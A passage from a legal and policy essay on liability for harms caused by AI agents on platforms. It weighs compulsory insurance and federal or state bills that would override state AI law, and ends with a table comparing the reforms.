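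Insurance could make platforms supervise agents even if the platforms weren't liable themselves. In the invented network from the economic example, 100,000 agents cause $500,000 of harm a month, so insurers would need to charge at least $5 per agent a month. Basic monitoring would cost the operator $1 per agent and halve the harm, reducing the premium to $2.50. If the operator passed this cost on, deployers would pay $3.50 per agent instead of $5. They would therefore prefer a network with basic monitoring, which would give the operator a reason to provide it. Registering agents in bulk would also become expensive. Insuring 500,000 of them on an unmonitored network would cost at least $2.5 million a month.

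This depends on the operator refusing uninsured agents, insurers being able to tell good monitoring from bad, and victims making claims. If only a fifth of victims made claims, the premium would be $1, and basic monitoring would cost more than it saved.

In Case A, an American court would still require the teacher to prove fault, because *Gertz* applies to deployers too. If she succeeded, an insurer would at least be available to pay her. European countries would be freer to drop the fault requirement.

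Deployer insurance would do less for the owners in Case B. Liability insurance pays for harm to other people, but each owner's own agent installed the add-on. The owners could claim against the deployer whose agent shared the link, but requiring agent developers to carry insurance would help them more. The add-on's author would be unlikely to buy insurance, and policies normally exclude deliberate harm.

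Insurers may not want to cover AI agents. Since January 2026, they have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability cover using standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for American insurers. They have little data on what agents do, and one faulty model could cause thousands of claims on the same day. A law could cap payouts and spread the largest losses across a shared fund, as countries do for nuclear accidents. This seems worth trying for agents that can spend money or install software, but for a hobbyist's agent that only posts about gardening, the paperwork could cost more than any harm the agent is likely to cause.

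### Federal bills that would override state law

Most of the law that would help American victims is state law, so federal bills that override state AI rules could matter as much as any new form of liability. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. ArcaMax reports that state laws on the use or deployment of models would stay in force. The draft became the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July.

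Anthropic circulated a rival draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) says the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risks. Anthropic has since said that the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would revise it.

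As reported, the clauses in both drafts concern safety rules for developers of advanced models, not ordinary claims for negligence or defamation. So the same people would pay in Cases A and B as now, and platform operators would have no new reason to supervise agents. A state law requiring networks to verify the owners of agents should survive the June draft, because such a law concerns how people use models. A developer would have only a weak argument that the draft overrides California's AB 316, because AB 316 limits what defendants can argue in court and doesn't regulate how models are developed.

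Anthropic's clause about courts could have more effect. After the Hugging Face break-in, California wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it tests its agents. If such an order suspended a dangerous model, OpenAI could argue that the clause prohibited the order, although the state could still seek penalties and compensation.

Senator Marsha Blackburn released a third proposal, the Trump America AI Act, as a discussion draft in March 2026. It would create new liability by requiring AI developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, and it would also change Section 230. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) notes that the draft would override some state AI rules but let states provide stronger protection, and that a general clause preserving state law might leave much of the existing patchwork of state rules in place.

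Supporters have a good argument for federal rules on AI development, because a company trains one model for the whole country and can't easily follow fifty sets of state rules. Critics object that Congress might remove state protections and replace them with too little. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the Obernolte–Trahan draft the best federal framework for advanced AI so far, but thinks that, as written, its effect on state laws would make it harmful overall. The critics' objection is weaker for agent platforms if states can still regulate how people use agents.

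An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would limit liability much more directly. Fortune (2026) reports that it would protect developers of advanced models from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. OpenAI supports the bill and Anthropic opposes it. The losses in Cases A and B are far too small for the bill to apply. A developer whose agent destroyed one owner's files might therefore have to pay for them, but might owe nothing if the same fault caused more than $1 billion in property damage.

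### The reforms compared

The table shows the most likely effects on a platform that hosts outside agents, unless it mentions the operator's own agent.

| Reform | Who pays | Expected oversight | Main side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 230 exception for AI output | The operator, for what its own agent writes | Tighter limits on the operator's own agent | Operators may avoid AI moderation |
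| Repeal of Section 230 | The operator, if it knew or should have known | Quick removal after complaints, and scanning of add-ons | Removal of lawful posts, and closure of small networks |
| AI LEAD Act | The developer, or the deployer if the developer can't pay | Little by platforms, but more safeguards in agents | Volunteers may stop publishing software |
| DSA exemption in return for duties | The victim until she complains, then possibly the operator of the chatbot | Complaint handling, and risk assessment by the largest services | Nobody compensates early victims of invented claims |
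| Duties for coordinators | No one directly, though a breach helps victims prove their case | Testing of instructions sent to many agents | Networks may stop giving useful instructions |
| Identification in return for an exemption | The identified deployer | Identity checks and logs, but little review of posts | Less privacy for deployers |
| Strict liability with compulsory insurance | The insurer of the deployer or developer | Basic monitoring, if it lowers premiums | Hobbyists may give up or use uninsured agents |
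| Federal override of state AI laws | The same people as now | No change | Fewer state safety rules for developers |
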